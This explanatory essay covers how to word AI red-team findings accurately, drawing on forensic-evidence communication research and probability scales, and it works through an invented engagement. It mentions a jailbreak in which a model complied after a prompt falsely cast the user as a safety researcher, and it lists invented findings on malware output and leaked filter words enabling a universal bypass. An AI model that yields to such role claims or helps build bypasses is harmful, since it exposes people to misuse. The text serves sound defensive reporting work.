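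**Categorical statements.** Forensic examiners have misjudged how strong their words sound. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) describes experiments in which online participants chose the stronger statement in each pair. They ranked "match", which many examiners consider weak, about level with a 1 in 10 million chance of a coincidental match. They ranked "identification" and "individualization", which examiners use for their strongest conclusions, as weaker, closer to 1 in 100,000. A red team could be just as wrong about how readers interpret "robust" or "bypass".

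A **random-match probability** is the chance that a randomly chosen person would share the features found in the evidence, so a smaller number means stronger evidence. In one of these experiments, 18% of the participants who compared two such probabilities thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. In another study, participants had to work out how many people in a city of 500,000 would have hair like the sample. Fewer than half succeeded with the easiest wording, and about a quarter did with a harder one.

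The same probability can also sound rare or common depending on the wording. Eldridge contrasts "the probability of a chance match is 1 in 100,000" with the statement that about 20 people in a city of two million would match. Similarly, the upper limit for result (b) sounds negligible as "at most 0.11%" and alarming as "up to 1,100 successes in a million attempts", so the report should give both.

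**Stated error rates.** Admitting that errors are possible has inconsistent effects. In one fingerprint experiment, the admission reduced the weight mock jurors gave the evidence, but a detailed explanation of the method could offset this. In another experiment, it lowered confidence in bite-mark evidence and slightly raised confidence in fingerprints. Four of the studies in the 2025 review gave error rates together with likelihood ratios, so their effects are hard to separate.

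Readers may also pay more attention to a tester's career than to test results. Eldridge describes two experiments, one online and one a realistic mock trial, in which the expert's experience influenced mock jurors most. Scientific validation of the method had a little influence in the online experiment and none in the mock trial. A red-team summary should therefore put a result such as "found 7 of 10 planted flaws" before any description of the testers' careers.

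### The transposed conditional and the weak evidence effect

A reader who takes "3 times as probable if no bypass exists" to mean "3 to 1 that no bypass exists" has transposed the conditional. Estimates of how common this mistake is vary widely with the test used. In one study, 86% of participants who had seen numerical likelihood ratios accepted at least one fallacious statement, compared with 26% of those who had seen a verbal description of the evidence's strength. In a later study, the figures were 93% and 84%. But participants may have agreed with sentences just because they resembled what they had read. In two studies that inferred the mistake from participants' own estimates, between 2% and 17% made it, depending on what they saw.

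In a 1998 study, criminal-justice professionals accepted fallacious statements about random-match probabilities 15% of the time, compared with 32% for forensic-science students and 69% for forensic-medicine students.

Explaining the likelihood ratio may not help much. In a 2025 experiment, participants watched video testimony that gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Among those who also heard an explanation, 13% appeared to commit the fallacy of transposing the conditional, compared with 17% of the others, and the researchers did not regard this as evidence of a benefit. One example in the explanation started from even odds, where multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer as the fallacy. Morrison and colleagues recommend avoiding such examples and using the ratio actually reported. They also want explanations tested further before anyone gives up on them.

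Weak evidence can push readers in the wrong direction, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues report two experiments with undergraduates and online recruits. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from NASW, an association of science writers, mock jurors who saw a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of guilt thought the defendant slightly more guilty than before, but those who read that the same evidence was "weak or limited" thought him less guilty.

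Another experiment, with 404 students and online recruits, compared ways of presenting the evidence in a burglary case. The table shows the share of participants who shifted their judgment in the wrong direction after weak evidence.

| How the expert expressed weak support | Participants who showed the effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two propositions | 38% |
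| Words with the full verbal scale | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

The effect may depend on which proposition the evidence favours, since it did not appear in the second of the 2013 experiments when the weak evidence favoured the defendant. It is still a serious risk for result (c), because readers could easily take "weak evidence that no bypass exists" as a hint that one does. The report should give the direction and the number together: "This result slightly lowers the probability that a bypass exists. The result is about 3 times as probable if there is no bypass as it is if there is one."

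### What nobody has tested

The verbal statements in the experiments described "support" for a proposition. None of the 17 papers tested the wording that the Forensic Science Regulator now recommends, "more probable if A is true than if B is true". Only one experiment included ratios that favoured the defence, so there is little evidence about how people read reassuring results.

Nearly all the participants read text and answered alone, whereas a board or a jury discusses what it has heard. Eldridge found no study comparing technical wording with plain English for forensic conclusions. Research on jury instructions suggests that the choice of wording matters, since university students understood instructions much less well when they contained legal jargon, complex sentences and the passive voice.

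More detail may also help some readers more than others. At the NIST workshop, Martire said that more detailed reports affected lay people's understanding but made little difference to legal practitioners, who were already better at telling forensic disciplines apart. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not yet show which format is best. They recommend that future studies focus on numerical ratios, possibly with words added, but never on words alone.

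### The English verbal scale

The table gives the full verbal scale from Annex B of the Forensic Science Regulator's 2026 guidance. The last column adds what each level would require of a red team that finds no bypass.

| Likelihood ratio | How the observations compare under the two propositions | Share of bypasses the team would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | "no more probable" | 33% to 100% |
| 3 to 10 | "slightly more probable" | 10% to 33% |
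| 10 to 100 | "more probable" | 1% to 10% |
| 100 to 1,000 | "much more probable" | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | "very much more probable" | 0.01% to 0.1% |

A single failed search will rarely justify more than "slightly more probable". The next level requires a team that misses at most one bypass in ten, and a trial with ten planted flaws is too small to establish that. Calling a failed search "strong evidence" is almost certainly an overstatement.

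The Regulator calls it illogical to work back from the words to a number. An expert may have chosen "slightly more probable" from experience, without ever having a number, and even if she had one, the phrase covers a wide range, from 3 to 10. Suppose a manager has three independent reports that each use this phrase, and he converts each phrase to a ratio and multiplies the three ratios. The combined ratio is 27 if he uses the bottom of the range each time and 1,000 if he uses the top.

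Another organisation may also use the same words for different numbers. "Much more probable" starts at a ratio of 100 in England but at 1,000 on a scale that Morrison and colleagues adapt from the European guideline. A ratio of 2.5 is "no more probable" in England but "slightly more probable" on the adapted scale.

Even printing the whole scale, as the Regulator requires, does not make readers agree on what its levels mean. *Perception problems of the verbal scale* measured how strong the expressions on such a scale sounded to 400 volunteers. Eldridge reports that in several studies of this kind, average ratings rose with each level, but ratings for neighbouring levels overlapped. "Weak" and "limited" were practically interchangeable, and so were "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong". In a small study of 14 people, interpretations varied widely even though everyone could see the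 full scale.

### Calibrated language in intelligence and climate reports

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists also assign numbers to phrases, but their phrases describe how probable a statement is, not how strongly one piece of evidence favours it. The table compares the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US intelligence analysts follow, with the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

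| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80% to 95% | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% | 66% to 100% |
| Unlikely | 20% to 45% | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% | 0% to 10% |

A developer who calls a serious failure "very unlikely" could mean a chance of nearly one in five on the first scale, but no more than one in ten on the second. Both organisations also separate probability from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence, because a sentence like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

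Such scales exist because people meant different probabilities by the same words. In 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what probability they had meant, and the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Defining the words solves only part of the problem. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret probability phrases in IPCC sentences, the answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought the answers closer to the official meaning.

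Context also affects how readers interpret a word. In an experiment that Eldridge describes, people gave "probable" a higher number when it referred to snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Likewise, a reader who distrusts a developer may take "a bypass is possible" to mean a higher probability than a reader who admires the developer would. Another study found that people interpreted information more accurately when the number came before the word, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)".

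A red team should therefore give the number first, add a word only if it helps, and define the word where it appears. It should use the intelligence or climate scale only for its own overall probability, and must then explain what it assumed before the test. The English wording fits better for the strength of a single result.

### What severity labels hide

Many red-team reports label each finding "critical", "high", "medium" or "low", and busy readers may look only at the label. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes a platform that rates severity automatically, links findings to security standards, and sums them up on dashboards that show a project's overall "risk posture". In a test of Meta's model Llama Scout, the platform's attacks succeeded about 85% of the time, and its worst finding scored 1.0, or "Critical". In that finding, the model complied after a prompt gave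 it the false role of a safety researcher.

A score of 1.0 may look like certain disaster. The invented findings below show what such a label can leave out.

| Finding | Label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrote malware once in 500 tries, and the program does not run. | Critical | The attack is unreliable and the output is useless. |
| The system writes working malware on every try. | Critical | This is far more serious than the first finding. |
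| The system always reveals which words its filter looks for. | Low | An attacker could use the list to build a universal bypass. |

Automatic labels also carry over the judge's mistakes. In result (a), only about four of the 12 flags are likely to be real. If a platform labelled each flag "critical" because of the subject of the request, the report would list about eight failed attacks as critical findings. An executive who saw the number fall from 12 to 9 after a repair might mistake a chance drop for progress.

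In a report for non-engineers, the team should define each label, state who or what assigned it, and put the main facts beside it. The first finding in the table might be written as "Critical (automatic rating). The system wrote the requested malware in 1 of 500 tries. An expert ran the program, and it did not work." Two people should also rate a sample of the findings separately, and the team should report how often the two agreed.

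### Three versions of the summary

The next two drafts summarise the invented engagement badly. The first overstates what the team learned:

> Leading experts attacked the system for 200 hours and confirmed that its safeguards cannot be bypassed. In the most dangerous category, 3,000 attacks had a 0% success rate. Only 3% of other attacks succeeded. The team has a proven ability to find 70% of flaws, so the residual risk is low.

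The second understates it:

> We tested the system in several ways. Our automated judge flagged some outputs, but such judges make mistakes, so the number flagged means little. We confirmed no successes in the most severe category, but this doesn't show that attacks in that category can't succeed. Our search for a universal bypass was inconclusive. These tests don't support any conclusions about the safeguards.

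The recommended version uses the figures and invented details from earlier sections and adds a few more:

> We found no universal bypass of the safeguards in version 2, but one may exist. The developer has since changed the output filter, so nobody should rely on our results for the current version until we have repeated the tests. Four testers searched for a universal bypass for 200 hours in total. To count, a method had to get usable answers to at least six of eight harmful questions, and our best method got three. This slightly lowers the probability that a bypass exists. In an earlier trial, our team found 7 of 10 planted flaws. If a real bypass is as easy to find as those flaws, our result is about 3 times as probable without a bypass as with one (range 1.5 to 15). A reader who thought a bypass 80% likely before our search should now put it at about 55%, and one who started at 20% should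 now be at about 7%. The result is weaker evidence if real bypasses are harder to find. We also made 3,000 attempts to get answers in the most severe category of harm. An expert read every output that our automated judge flagged and confirmed no successes. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attempts like ours could still be as high as 0.11% (95% upper limit). Attackers who adapt their methods may do better. For other harmful requests, we made one attempt at each of 400 goals. The judge flagged 12 answers (3.0%) as breaking the developer's policy, but no expert has read them. After correcting for the judge's known errors, our best estimate of the success rate is 1.1% (95% interval 0 to 3.6%, not counting uncertainty about those errors). Attackers who try repeatedly may succeed on many more goals. In the search for a bypass, we did not use images, languages other than English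 or automated attacks, and we did not test the system as an agent. We have not assessed whether an attacker could cause harm with the outputs or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer paid for this work and corrected two factual errors in our draft.

The table explains the main changes.

| Wording in the bad drafts | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "confirmed that its safeguards cannot be bypassed" | The team may have missed a bypass. | The first sentence reports the failed search and the remaining doubt. |
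| "0% success rate" | A count of zero does not establish a rate of zero. | An upper limit, as a percentage and as a count |
| "Only 3% of other attacks succeeded" | This treats every flag as a success, and "only" tells readers how to feel about the number. | Raw and corrected rates, without "only" |
| "proven ability to find 70% of flaws" | The trial had ten planted flaws, which may differ from real ones. | The actual count, with the assumption behind its use |
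| "the residual risk is low" | The team did not study attackers, other barriers or damage. | A statement of what the team did not assess |
| "the figure means little" | The judge's error rates are known, so the team can correct the figure. | A corrected rate with its interval |
| "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" | The team made 3,000 attempts, which rule out a high success rate for attempts like these. | The upper limit and its conditions |
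| "inconclusive" | Readers can't tell whether the search stopped early, half succeeded or found nothing. | The hours, the definition of success and the best partial result |

Even experts disagree about what "inconclusive" means. According to Koch, participants at the NIST workshop used it for anything from unsuitable evidence to a mixture of similarities and differences.

The recommended version begins with the main result because, as one workshop speaker explained, people prefer to hear the main point before the details, while scientists tend to put their conclusions last. Its examples start from prior probabilities of 80% and 20% because, at 50%, a correct calculation would give the same answer as transposing the conditional. The examples may not help, since in two earlier experiments, charts that converted prior probabilities to posterior ones did not bring mock jurors closer to the right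 answer.

### Checks before release

These checks come mostly from forensic practice. Their effect on readers of red-team reports is unknown, but most take little work compared with the testing.

**Blind review.** The Regulator considers peer review more informative about consistency when the reviewer does not know the first expert's opinion. A red team can give a colleague the logs, the results and the question, and ask for a written conclusion before showing the draft. For result (c), the reviewer might think the team would usually miss half of all possible kinds of bypass, and so reach a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3.3. The report should then explain the disagreement as well as giving any average. The Regulator also expects experts to tell the court how much competent experts' opinions are likely to differ.

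The reviewer should look for missing information as well as mistakes. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined reports and testimony from several forensic fields in one Australian case and found that they often left out critical content, especially about the experts' ability and about consistency. It warns that such evidence may look "conventionally complete, while remaining logically opaque". A red-team report with pages of transcripts but no detection rate would have the same gap. A good reviewer of the recommended summary would also ask why no expert has read the 12 flagged answers, and would delay the release by an afternoon so that one can.

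Someone should check each sentence of the summary against the passage in the technical text that supports it, and mark any condition the summary omits. For example, "about 3 times as probable" depends on the assumption that real bypasses are as easy to find as planted ones. If there is no room for a condition, the summary should also leave out the claim that depends on it.

The team can also test the summary on a few people who resemble its intended readers, asking them before and after reading how likely they think a universal bypass is. A person who moves from 80% to 55% has used the result about as the team intended. A drop from 80% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of 36, so the wording is too reassuring. A rise to 85% may be the weak evidence effect. Five or ten readers are enough to reveal a sentence that confuses several of them, but too few to measure how common a misreading is.

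**Slides and spoken briefings.** FBI examiners often made stronger claims in testimony than in their written reports, and other people can restate a result even more strongly. Lawyers at the NIST workshop said that laboratories rarely learn when a lawyer misstates their findings in a closing argument, because transcript reviewers concentrate on the expert's testimony. A red team should therefore ask to see the developer's slides, press release and sales material before anyone uses them, and check their claims against the report.

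Someone from the team should attend important briefings and record the questions and the team's answers. If an executive raises a question the team has not considered, the team can follow the Regulator's advice to expert witnesses and ask for time to work out a proper answer. If there is no time, the speaker should make the limits of the answer clear, often just by saying "We haven't tested that."

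**The report should disclose who paid for the work and who edited the text.** Court rules in England and Wales require experts to disclose anything that might undermine their reliability, credibility or impartiality. For a red team, this includes who paid, whether payment depended on the result, whether the team hopes for more work from the developer, and who could change the text. The report should list the changes the developer requested and say which the team accepted. These disclosures may make readers trust the report less. Eldridge notes that listeners discount a speaker's judgment if they think the speaker's working environment has biased it. That response is fair when the conflict of interest is real, and readers need to know about the conflict to adjust for it.

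**A duty to correct.** The contract should let the team correct the report after release without the developer's permission, and name the person responsible for corrections. The team should issue a correction if it finds an error in its data, if somebody discovers a flaw that the team reported looking for and not finding, or if the developer misquotes the findings in public. It should send the correction to everyone who received the report and put it at the top of the original document. If another team broke the safeguard in the invented engagement, the notice might read: "Correction, 3 August: another team has found a universal bypass of version 2 after 30 hours of work. We searched for 200 hours and missed it. We withdraw our estimate of how likely such a bypass is."
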